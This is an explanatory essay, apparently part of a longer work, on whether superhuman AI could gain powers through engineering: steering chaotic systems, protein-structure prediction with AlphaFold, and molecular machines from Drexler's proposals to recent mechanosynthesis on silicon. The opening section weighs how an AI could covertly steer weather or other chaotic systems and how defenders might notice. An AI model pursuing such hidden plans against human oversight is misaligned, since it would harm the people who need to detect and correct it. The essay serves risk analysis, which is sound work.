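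Chaos can even reduce the effort needed to control a system, because a small push at the right moment has a large effect later. In the early 1980s NASA engineers used small amounts of fuel and several passes by the Moon to redirect an old spacecraft, ISEE-3, to a comet that it reached in 1985. They could measure the spacecraft's position and correct its path as it went, so they did not need to predict its three-body motion perfectly.

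The weather would be much harder to steer. AI Impacts notes that people can already influence it slightly by seeding clouds, and that controlling it would mean adjusting the inputs every day as new errors grew. Predicting the effect of each adjustment would require detailed measurements of the air over a huge area. An AI with enough sensors and aircraft might alter a storm a few days in advance, within the range of a good forecast, but it could not cause a particular hurricane next year with a single intervention today.

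Defenders cannot count on chaos to stop a superhuman AI, but steering a chaotic system by feedback would make the AI's plan easier to notice, because it would have to keep watching and acting. Experimenting would also make the plan easier to notice. If the AI lost contact with the system, its influence would soon become unpredictable. Anyone else steering the same system could also correct for the AI's pushes without knowing where they came from.

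## Protein folding, predicted without simulating the physics

Neural networks have greatly reduced the computation needed for weather forecasts but have not extended their range by much. They achieved more with proteins, because they could predict structures that direct calculation could find only in the easiest cases.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, typically a few hundred of them, which are small molecules that come in 20 kinds. In water the chain folds into a particular shape, often within seconds, and the shape largely determines what the protein does, such as carrying oxygen or digesting food. More than sixty years ago the biochemist Christian Anfinsen proposed that the sequence of amino acids determines the shape, because an unfolded protein can fold again by itself in a test tube. The forces involved are electrical and follow from the same equation that describes electrons in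 any other molecule.

Biologists can read protein sequences cheaply from DNA and know billions of them, but measuring a single protein's shape can take months or years. They therefore spent some fifty years looking for a way to calculate the shape from the sequence.

### Levinthal's count of possible shapes

In a 1969 talk, *How to Fold Graciously*, the molecular biologist Cyrus Levinthal estimated that a chain of 150 amino acids could take 10³⁰⁰ shapes. The chain can rotate about some 300 of its bonds, so his figure corresponds to ten positions for each bond. Real proteins fold in a few seconds, and he thought they could try at most about 10⁸ shapes in that time. Even at one shape every femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), trying all 10³⁰⁰ would take 10²⁸⁵ seconds, while the universe is about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old.

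This became known as Levinthal's paradox, and it made folding look almost impossible to calculate. But Levinthal himself concluded that since proteins do fold, they cannot be trying shapes at random. He suggested that neighbouring amino acids quickly form small stable structures, which then guide the rest of the chain.

Zwanzig, Szabo and Bagchi (1992), in *Levinthal's paradox*, showed mathematically that a protein needs very little guidance. We can see why from a simple example. Suppose a chain has 100 links, each with one right position and two wrong ones, and each link changes position a billion times a second. Without guidance, only one arrangement in 3¹⁰⁰, or 5 × 10⁴⁷, has every link right, and the chain would take about 10²⁹ years to find it. Now suppose a wrong position costs an extra energy of 2*kT*, where *kT* is roughly the energy of thermal motion. Each link is then right with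 a probability of

1/(1 + 2e⁻²) ≈ 0.79,

and all 100 are right about once in 25 billion arrangements. The chain now finds its shape in about a quarter of a second.

Levinthal's count therefore limits only a search that has no guidance along the way. In 1998 computer scientists proved that finding the lowest-energy fold is as hard as any problem in NP, even in a simplified model where the chain lies on a grid. That proof concerns the worst case and, as with electrons in materials, need not apply to natural examples. Evolution has mostly kept sequences that fold reliably, and Levinthal doubted that a random chain of 150 amino acids would need to have a unique shape.

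### Simulating every atom

The direct way to predict folding is molecular dynamics. A program calculates the force on every atom, moves each atom slightly according to Newton's laws, and repeats. Solving Schrödinger's equation at every step would take far too long, so the program uses a force field, a set of approximate formulas for the forces between atoms.

Each step of a simulation can cover only a femtosecond or two, because the atoms vibrate so fast. The quickest proteins fold in microseconds, but others take milliseconds or seconds. A supercomputer can divide a large protein among many processors, but each step can't start until the previous one finishes, so extra processors help more with simulating larger systems than with simulating longer periods of time.

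In 2008 D. E. Shaw Research began running Anton, a supercomputer it had designed specifically for molecular dynamics simulations. In *Millisecond-Scale Molecular Dynamics Simulations on Anton*, Shaw, Dror and colleagues reported speeds of more than 15 microseconds of simulated time per day, about a hundred times faster than general-purpose machines. They simulated one small protein for 1,031 microseconds, when the longest published run was 10 microseconds. The third version of the machine, described in *Anton 3* (Shaw and Moraes, 2021), simulates a million atoms at 100 microseconds per day. The table shows what these speeds mean in practice.

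| Simulated time | Steps of 2 femtoseconds | First Anton | Anton 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 microseconds | 5 × 10⁹ | 16 hours | 2.4 hours |
| 1 millisecond | 5 × 10¹¹ | 67 days | 10 days |
| 1 second | 5 × 10¹⁴ | 183 years | 27 years |

The method works for small, fast-folding proteins. *Atomic level characterization of the structural dynamics of proteins* (2010) reports that two of them, simulated from fully stretched chains, folded after 38 and 68 microseconds to within about 0.1 nanometres of their measured shapes. The next year, in *How Fast-Folding Proteins Fold*, Lindorff-Larsen, Piana and colleagues simulated 12 proteins of 10 to 80 amino acids for about 8 milliseconds in total and saw more than 400 folding or unfolding events. The force field was good but not perfect. One of the proteins they first chose did not keep its shape in the simulation, so they replaced it with a relative.

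Most proteins are larger and fold more slowly than these. *How Do Proteins Fold?* (2025) still describes simulating the folding of biologically relevant proteins as requiring a prohibitive amount of computation, even on modern supercomputers.

### What AlphaFold 2 used instead of simulation

John Jumper, who worked on the 2010 simulations, later led the DeepMind team that built AlphaFold 2, a neural network that takes a different approach. It starts from the protein's sequence, related sequences from other organisms and, where they exist, the measured shapes of a few similar proteins.

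The related sequences contain indirect evidence about the protein's shape. Two amino acids far apart on the chain may touch once it folds. If a mutation makes one of them larger, the protein may no longer fit together unless the other becomes smaller, so pairs that touch tend to change together over millions of years. *Starting at Go* recounts that researchers turned to such statistical clues around 2010, as they gradually realised that physics alone would not give them atomic accuracy.

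*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) explains how the network uses these clues. The network builds a table with an entry for every pair of amino acids and refines it many times. Some refinements compare three amino acids at once, because their distances must be consistent. If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C. Another part of the network turns the table into positions in space, and the whole network then runs again, starting from its previous answer.

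AlphaFold 2 never simulates the chain folding. At the end, a conventional force field makes small corrections to the predicted structure, but this doesn't make it more accurate on the usual measures. A prediction for a protein of 384 amino acids takes about a minute on one graphics processor.

The team trained the network on shapes that the Protein Data Bank, a public archive, had released by 30 April 2018. The archive then held about 140,000 entries, many for the same or similar proteins. By 2021 experimenters had measured the shapes of around 100,000 different proteins. The team also used an early version of the network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 other sequences, and trained the final version partly on the most reliable predictions.

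AlphaFold 2 competed in CASP14, the 2020 round of a contest held every two years since 1994. Competitors predict shapes that experimenters have measured but not yet published, so nobody can look up the answers. AlphaFold 2's median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.096 nanometres, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry's was 0.28 nanometres. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, who helped judge the contest, wrote in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that many of the predictions were essentially indistinguishable from the measured shapes. Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry (Fortune, 2025).

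### The measurements behind the shortcut

AlphaFold 2 showed that the result of a calculation can be easy to predict even when the calculation itself is hopelessly long. It can predict a protein's final shape without following how the chain folds. Regularities in natural proteins help, since they descend from common ancestors and reuse the same kinds of local structure.

Yudkowsky had made a similar argument, which *A critique of Yudkowsky's protein folding heuristic* summarises before criticising it. Evolution works by small random changes, yet it has repeatedly found sequences that fold and do something useful. The relation between sequence and shape must therefore be fairly regular, so a machine with enough data and computing power should be able to learn it. The argument is good for proteins like those evolution has found, but it gives less reason to expect success with molecules that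 did not evolve.

Predicting structures without simulating the physics also depended on decades of measurement. The blogger couteiral estimates in *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough* that training AlphaFold 2 would cost about $80,000 at 2026 prices. People who run the Protein Data Bank have estimated that measuring one structure again would cost around $100,000, so repeating the measurements for the 140,000 entries it held in 2018 would cost about $14 billion. *Protein Dynamics Beyond Structure Prediction* (Griffié, Shashkova and colleagues, 2026) credits the success as much to experiments and data sharing as to better algorithms.

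A more intelligent designer of algorithms might have matched AlphaFold 2's accuracy several years sooner. By 2010 the archive held about 70,000 structures, and cheap sequencing was producing related sequences in large numbers, though computers were much slower then. In 1990 the archive held only about 500 structures, far too few to train a network like AlphaFold 2. Nobody knows whether a far greater intelligence could have found a shortcut from the physics alone, with hardly any measured structures.

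### Predictions beyond single chains

Predicting the structure of single protein chains is now nearly a solved problem. *CASP16 protein monomer structure prediction assessment* found that competitors in CASP16, the 2024 round, got the overall fold right for every target. Average accuracy has almost stopped improving, probably because the measurements are themselves uncertain. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2026) reports that the predictions helped a judge suggest improvements to three of the measured structures.

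AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's structure much less accurately when it has fewer than about 30 related sequences to work from, and having more than 100 improves accuracy only slightly.

Many proteins work by joining with others to form complexes. Competitors now predict most complexes well, but those with antibodies are difficult. An antibody and its target do not evolve together over millions of years, so their sequences don't show where they touch. *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16* reports that more than 30% of the complexes were very hard to predict, especially those with antibodies, and that each group got only about a quarter of the hard ones right.

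The structure of RNA, a relative of DNA that also folds, is even harder to predict. When no similar structure was known, nearly all the predictions were poor, and neural networks did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues think the main reason is probably a lack of data, since the archive released only 116 RNA-only structures in 2024.

AlphaFold 3, the 2024 successor, had a median error of just over 0.1 nanometres for drug-like molecules attached to proteins. Chemists need about that accuracy, so roughly half the predictions were good enough. But most of the proteins were well-known drug targets with similar complexes already in the archive. Kryshtafovych and colleagues cite another test in which accuracy fell dramatically for complexes unlike any known ones. A British project, OpenBind, aims to measure 500,000 new complexes in five years, several times the number of structures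 AlphaFold 2 learned from.

Changing a single amino acid can stop a protein from working. *Practical outcomes from CASP16 for users in need of biomolecular structure prediction* (Abriata and Dal Peraro, 2025) lists the effects of mutations among the remaining challenges. A single change barely alters the set of related sequences, so a network that relies on them may predict nearly the same shape whether or not the mutation is harmful.

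**Moving and disordered proteins.** Many proteins switch between several shapes, and some have no fixed shape until they attach to a partner. Ten targets in CASP16 each had several distinct shapes. The judges counted five partial successes, only one of which included an accurate prediction of a shape nobody had seen. Griffié and colleagues add that researchers can't learn from a predicted shape how the chain reaches it, how long folding takes or how it sometimes goes wrong. Researchers have no archive of folding paths comparable to the Protein Data Bank.

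Simulations can supply some of the missing data. *Accelerating Protein Molecular Dynamics Simulation with DeepJump* (dos Santos Costa and Ponnapati, 2025) presents a network, trained on simulated motion, that predicts how fast-folding proteins fold, about 1,000 times faster than simulation could. *BioEmu2* (Gastegger, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general model trained on both measured shapes and simulations. It can jump ahead by microseconds, whereas a simulation moves the atoms every femtosecond.

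In one test, BioEmu2 modelled a disordered piece of a protein called PUMA, which folds into a helix as it attaches to another protein. The 500 runs covered more than three seconds of simulated time, which would take about 90 years to simulate at 100 microseconds a day. PUMA reached its measured position in 78% of the runs, usually after first settling in a slightly wrong position.

BioEmu2 is still far from replacing simulation. For proteins and their complexes, it reproduces only about half the states found in simulations. Its energies are typically off by 0.7 to 1.2 kilocalories per mole, so its estimates of how often a state occurs are off by a factor of about three to seven. Gastegger and colleagues do not regard its timing of slow processes as established. An earlier version, also trained on measured stabilities, still does better on single proteins. A network trained on simulations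 needs fewer experiments, but it can also learn the force field's errors.

**Newly designed proteins.** A designer starts from a desired shape or function and looks for a sequence that will produce it. David Baker of the University of Washington received the other half of the 2024 Nobel Prize for protein design. In 2023 his group used a neural network, RFdiffusion, to design proteins that attach to five chosen targets, and about 19% of the designs they tested in the laboratory worked. Their earlier, more physics-based methods had usually succeeded less than 1% of the time. BindCraft, a 2025 program that uses AlphaFold 2 to design proteins, succeeded 10% to 100% of the time, depending on the target.

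These designs have no evolutionary relatives, yet AlphaFold 2 often predicts their shapes correctly, so it must have learned something more general than how to infer a protein's shape from its relatives. But designers also make the task easier by favouring simple, stable shapes and discarding candidates for which the network's predictions have low confidence. Designing a protein that attaches to a target is also much easier than designing one that speeds up a chosen reaction as well as natural enzymes do.

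### Folding as evidence about superintelligence

Yudkowsky has said that as early as 2008 he expected a superintelligence to be able to solve protein folding. Critics asked how he could know the problem was solvable, and some suggested it might take planet-sized computers. AlphaFold 2, which was nowhere near a superintelligence, then predicted most protein shapes with ordinary hardware. Yudkowsky concludes that people shouldn't declare a problem too hard for an AI just because the obvious calculation is too long.

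The warning also applies to titotal's argument about band gaps. One reader pointed out that the equations behind folding are just as hard to solve, and that AlphaFold predicted structures without solving them. Another replied that AlphaFold had not entirely solved folding, because it relied on related sequences. Both readers are right. The critics were wrong about what could be predicted, but AlphaFold needed data that physics alone did not supply.

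titotal's answer is that predicting a protein's shape is far easier than predicting how a new molecular device will behave. A device has to respond to signals and work alongside other parts, so its designer would be stacking one uncertain model on another. titotal thinks it unlikely that even a superintelligence would get such a device right on the first try.

In the CASP16 competition, entrants had to rank drug-like molecules by how strongly they attach to a protein. The best rankings put only about 71% of pairs in the right order, when guessing would give 50%. The rankings did not improve after the organisers supplied the measured structures, so even knowing the shape was not enough to predict this fairly simple property well.

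But a superintelligence could avoid the hardest predictions by choosing parts whose behaviour is unusually easy to predict, as protein designers already do.

Much also depends on whether the designer can test the parts separately. Suppose a device needs ten new parts, each with a 20% chance of working as designed. The chance that all ten work on the first try is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If the designer can test each part separately, they need about five attempts per part, or 50 tests in all. Raising the success rate to 90% would cut this to about 11 tests, but a device built without testing the parts first would still work only 35% of the time, even if parts that work alone always work together.

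## Molecular machines, perhaps allowed by known physics but not built

The molecular machines that titotal discusses would need no new laws of physics, but titotal doubts an AI could get them right on the first try. Writers on AI risk discuss such machines because they might give a superhuman AI large new capabilities through engineering alone.

The idea goes back to a talk the physicist Richard Feynman gave in December 1959. In the published version, *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* (Feynman, 1960), he says he is describing what people could do "if the laws are what we think", whereas anti-gravity would be possible only if they are not. He calculated that, at 100 atoms per bit, the text of 24 million large books would fit into a speck of dust about an eighth of a millimetre wide. Living cells already store information more densely, using about 50 atoms of DNA per bit.

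Feynman also saw nothing in physics to stop people from arranging atoms one by one, as long as the result was chemically stable. He suggested building remote-controlled hands at a quarter of normal size, using them to build hands a quarter of their own size, and so on. He expected some trouble because very small parts stick to each other.

### Drexler's estimates

The American engineer Eric Drexler worked out a detailed proposal for molecular machines in his book *Nanosystems* (1992). In ordinary chemistry, molecules drift in a liquid or gas and react when they happen to collide. Drexler proposed machines that hold a reactive molecule and press it against a chosen spot, so that a bond forms only there. He called this mechanosynthesis. The machines would be stiff, dry and made of materials like diamond.

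Small machines can work fast. If an arm a metre long makes one stroke a second, an arm a millionth as long makes a million strokes a second at the same tip speed. Drexler's simplest machine, which Freitas and Merkle (2004) describe in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, would have about 100 moving parts and 20 million atoms, and fit in a cube 100 nanometres wide. It could tolerate one error in 100 million operations. More advanced machines would make one error in 10¹⁵ operations.

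Drexler also designed a factory that would turn a solution of small organic molecules into about a kilogram of product in an hour. We can roughly check this against his other figures. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so the factory would have to place 1.4 × 10²² atoms a second. If each machine places a million a second, that takes 1.4 × 10¹⁶ machines. If each were 100 nanometres wide, together they would fill about a tablespoon. If each step wasted one electronvolt, the factory would give off about 2 kilowatts of heat, similar to an electric kettle. None of this conflicts with known physics, but it assumes that the reactions work.

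### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, denied that such machines would work. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he argued that a machine would need several fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction. The fingers would be made of atoms too, so they would be too fat to fit in a space only about a nanometre wide. They would also be too sticky, because the atoms would bond to them.

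In 2003 the two men exchanged letters, which Chemical & Engineering News printed in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003). Drexler answered that his machines had no such fingers and would move whole molecules, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes, the molecular machines in cells, don't need fingers either.

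Smalley then asked where the enzymes would come from. He wrote that enzymes need water, and that chemistry in water cannot make silicon crystals, steel or most other materials used in modern technology. Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. They would work more like ordinary factories, with conveyors and computers, and would avoid most unwanted reactions by keeping molecules apart until they were in position. If two molecules reacted in the wrong way, the designer would change the angle, the neighbouring atoms or the product.

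In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He thought the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers. Smalley was also wrong that enzymes work only in water, since chemists had shown in the 1980s that many work in organic solvents. But Smalley's last objection was a good one, and neither man could settle it by argument, because the length of that list depends on how particular molecules behave. In *A Matter of Size* (2006), the US National Research Council considered whether such manufacturing was feasible. It found the reliability of such systems very difficult to predict, knew of no experiments that could support a prediction, and recommended doing some. The Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, quotes these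 findings in *national academies nanotechnology report calls for experimentation toward molecular manufacturing*.

### What living cells prove

Every cell shows that molecular machines can build things, including copies of themselves. A bacterial ribosome is about 20 nanometres wide. It reads instructions from RNA and joins some 20 amino acids a second into a protein, with about one mistake per 10,000 amino acids. The machinery that copies a bacterium's DNA adds as many as 1,000 units a second and makes at most one lasting mistake per billion units.

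DNA copying is this accurate because the cell corrects its mistakes. The copying enzyme puts in a wrong unit about once in 100,000 steps but removes most of these errors itself, and repair enzymes fix others. A builder can therefore get very reliable results from fairly unreliable steps if it can find and undo mistakes.

Cells are weaker evidence for the machines Drexler had in mind. They work in water, thermal motion shakes their soft parts, and they rely on molecules meeting by chance. They show that molecular machines are possible, but not that dry, stiff ones would work or be a million times faster.

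Researchers have built molecular structures and machines from DNA and protein, as cells do. Since 2006 they have folded long strands of DNA into chosen shapes by adding short strands that pin certain parts together. In 2022 a group in Munich used this method to build a rotary motor driven by an electric field. The same year, David Baker's group designed proteins that fit together as an axle and a ring, and in 2025 it designed enzymes that break a common type of chemical bond. Within work on molecular machines, AI has so far helped most with protein design, through programs such as AlphaFold.

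### From diamond to silicon

titotal's *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (2023) tells what happened when people tried to follow Drexler's route directly. In the early 2000s, Robert Freitas, Ralph Merkle and others set up a project to build a molecular factory, starting with a tool that would place a pair of carbon atoms on diamond. Nearly all of its work was theoretical. In one simulation, the tool pulled the carbon away again four times out of five. A later and more detailed simulation had it succeed every time, which titotal found hard to believe.

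Only one group, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, tried experiments. He told titotal that they spent ten months on diamond and got no more than a few blurred images. The needle of an atomic microscope often loses its sharp end. On silicon, an experimenter can usually sharpen the needle again by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that. The group switched to silicon, where they used the needle to flip atoms back and forth but did not place any.

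titotal concluded that placing even one pair of carbon atoms had proved too hard, and guessed that molecular factories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Supporters had a poor record of prediction. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected the technology by 2010.

Experimenters have since placed the carbon pairs, though on silicon instead of diamond. CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa, inverted the usual microscope, in which a metal needle whose exact shape is unknown scans a flat surface. In the company's version, identical molecules stand upright on the surface, and a flat silicon chip moves above them. Each molecule is both the needle that images the chip and the tool that changes it. *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (2025) reports that this method removed a single hydrogen atom from silicon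 by mechanical control alone.

In May 2026, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) described how to add carbon in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*. The tool is a small cage of atoms with three legs. On top, a germanium atom holds a pair of carbon atoms capped with iodine. Placing the pair takes several steps:

1. The chip has a coat of hydrogen, which keeps it from reacting. Electric pulses remove two hydrogen atoms where the carbon is to go.
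2. A higher voltage knocks the iodine off the tool and exposes the carbon.
3. With the voltage at zero, the chip moves towards the tool in steps of 0.05 nanometres, backing off after each one, until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
4. As the chip pulls back, the bond between germanium and carbon breaks, and the carbon pair settles on the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts. Cowie and colleagues arranged nine pairs in an X and added a second pair on top of another to make a chain of four carbon atoms, a structure nobody had reported before. Making two such chains side by side takes four transfers, each of which succeeded between 84% and 97% of the time. At those rates, all four would succeed about 70% of the time.

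| | Steps per second | Errors per step |
|---|---|---|
| Drexler's simplest machine (estimate) | 1,000,000 | up to 1 in 100 million |
| Ribosome | 20 | 1 in 10,000 |
| DNA copying in bacteria | up to 1,000 | 1 in a billion or fewer |
| Carbon pairs on silicon, 2026 | far below 1 | 7 in 100 |

The error rate is still about seven million times higher than Drexler's simplest machine could tolerate. With a 93% success rate per step, a pattern of 1,000 pairs would be made without errors about once in 10³⁰ attempts, so larger structures would need some way of correcting mistakes. If each round of checking found and repaired 99% of the remaining errors, four rounds would bring the error rate within Drexler's limit. Nobody has demonstrated checking and repair that reliable, although the company's researchers have picked up loose silicon atoms left by earlier steps.

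The work also takes place at 4 kelvins in an extremely good vacuum, and each transfer uses up one tool molecule. The work answers titotal's remark about a single pair of atoms and weakens Smalley's claim that mechanical positioning lacks the necessary control. It doesn't yet show that his list of reliable reactions is long, and it is very far from a factory.

### How much trial and error an inventor needs

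Timothy Lee, the journalist who writes Understanding AI, thinks people who expect sudden powers from superhuman AI forget how much experimentation inventions take. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials for the filament of his light bulb. Lee is not sure that advanced molecular machines are physically possible. Even if they are, he expects that building them would take years of painstaking experiments and equipment as complex and expensive as the machines that make advanced computer chips. He also expects that the AI would need a lot of help from people, who would want to know what they were working on.

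He put this to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to spread concern about AI. Bostrom agreed it was a challenge, but said a smarter designer would need less measurement, because it could choose structures that work over a wide range of values instead of ones that need some quantity to be exactly right. He compared this to Lego bricks, which click into place without anyone measuring them.

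For example, suppose a part works only if one bond is stronger than another, and calculations of the difference have a typical error of 0.1 eV. If the errors follow a bell curve, a part with a calculated difference of 0.03 eV has about a 62% chance of working. With a calculated difference of 0.3 eV, the chance is 99.9%, even though the calculations are no more accurate.

In Ottawa, Blue, Morin and colleagues (*Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, 2026) used the germanium tool on bare silicon, without the coat of hydrogen. As the tool pulls away, either the germanium-carbon bond or the carbon-silicon bond may break. They calculated strengths of 5.21 and 5.18 eV respectively, a difference too small to help much in predicting which bond will break. The tool left its carbon behind in 107 of 197 attempts, and it often pulled out a silicon atom instead.

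Blue and colleagues wanted a tool that would always remove silicon, so they replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which strengthened the first bond to 5.49 eV. They also shortened the legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in 163 of 163 attempts, 100 of them at 77 kelvins, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. This is good evidence for Bostrom's point, since a rough calculation was enough once the margin was large. But 163 successes are still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 2%, so only many more trials could show whether the tool was reliable enough for a factory.

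Wide margins also limit what a designer can make. A tool that binds carbon so firmly will not release it. To place carbon, Cowie and colleagues had to keep the germanium tool, so they prepared the surface instead, which raised the figure from 54% to 93%. The simple calculation gave no reason to expect such a high figure, since it made the bond that had to break slightly stronger than the one that had to hold. A fuller simulation did reproduce the transfer.

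The project fits Lee's description in other ways. The paper by Blue and colleagues has 58 authors, and the company had to build its own microscopes and invent a way to make the tool molecules. An AI could have planned much of this sooner, but someone would still have had to build the equipment.

Moriarty's ten months of work with diamond are less clear evidence for Lee's view. Moriarty had said in 2004 that even the most basic reaction in the plan was nearly impossible in practice, and diamond was already known to be hard. An AI that knew what experimenters know might well have started with silicon, although titotal presents the trouble with the microscope tip as something a theorist could hardly have foreseen.

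In a reply to titotal's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, accepted that ordinary human research would probably not produce molecular factories within our lifetimes. He asked whether a million superintelligences could do it in a few years. He expected them to have many clever ideas, but was unsure whether experiments or computing power would limit them more. He guessed a 50% chance of some very powerful device of this kind, but only a 5% chance that it would use diamond-like materials, because so many other designs might be good enough.

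titotal answered that experiments would be the limit. Laboratories staffed by people work at human speed, and an automated laboratory would itself take people more than a few years to build. Kokotajlo thought that with a whole country's cooperation it might take less than a year, or a couple of years at most. Both men said their numbers were guesses. They agree on more than their exchange suggests, since titotal also puts the chance that some self-replicating machine more impressive than bacteria is possible at above 95%, if it can use any material. What divides them is mostly how fast a very capable AI could build and run laboratories, and chemistry alone cannot answer that.

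### How far present technology is from its limits

Even when the relevant physical laws are completely known, some technologies can still improve a great deal and others hardly at all. We can often tell which by comparing the best existing device with the limit those laws set.

Computer chips are an example with a lot of room. In 1961 Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed that erasing one bit of information must release at least

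*kT* ln 2

of heat. With Boltzmann's constant for *k* and a room temperature of about 300 kelvins for *T*, this is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Nvidia's B200, a widely used AI chip, draws about 1,000 watts and does roughly 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so each operation takes about 4.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules. That is some 150 million times Landauer's minimum for one bit.

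The comparison is a little unfair, because multiplying two numbers takes many small steps. If we allow 1,000 steps that each erase a bit, the chip uses about 150,000 times the minimum. Chips also have to be reliable. Random thermal motion flips a switch with probability of about e^(−*E*/*kT*), where *E* is the energy that holds the switch in place. To keep this probability below one in 10²⁰, *E* has to be at least 46*kT*. If each step dissipates that much energy, the minimum rises to about 1.9 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation, and the B200 still uses more than 2,000 times as much.

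Landauer's minimum is not a final limit, because it applies only to erasing information. In 1973 his colleague Charles Bennett showed that a computer can in principle do any calculation without erasing anything along the way. Such a computer would have to run slowly to save much energy, and nobody has built one that competes with ordinary chips.

Computers could also be made smaller. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* gives each logic gate in a mechanical computer designed by Drexler a volume of about 16 cubic nanometres, equal to a cube 2.5 nanometres wide. A four-transistor gate on the B200 takes up about 30,000 square nanometres, nearly 5,000 times the area of one face of that cube. Data storage could shrink even more. A 2-terabyte memory card the size of a fingernail uses about 500 million atoms per bit, counting the casing, which is ten million times as many as DNA uses.

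At the other extreme, the best large electric generators already turn about 99% of the mechanical energy they receive into electricity. Because energy is conserved, a perfect generator would produce only about 1% more, however intelligent its designer. An AI might still make generators lighter or cheaper, and the turbines that drive many of them have more room for improvement before they reach Carnot's limit.
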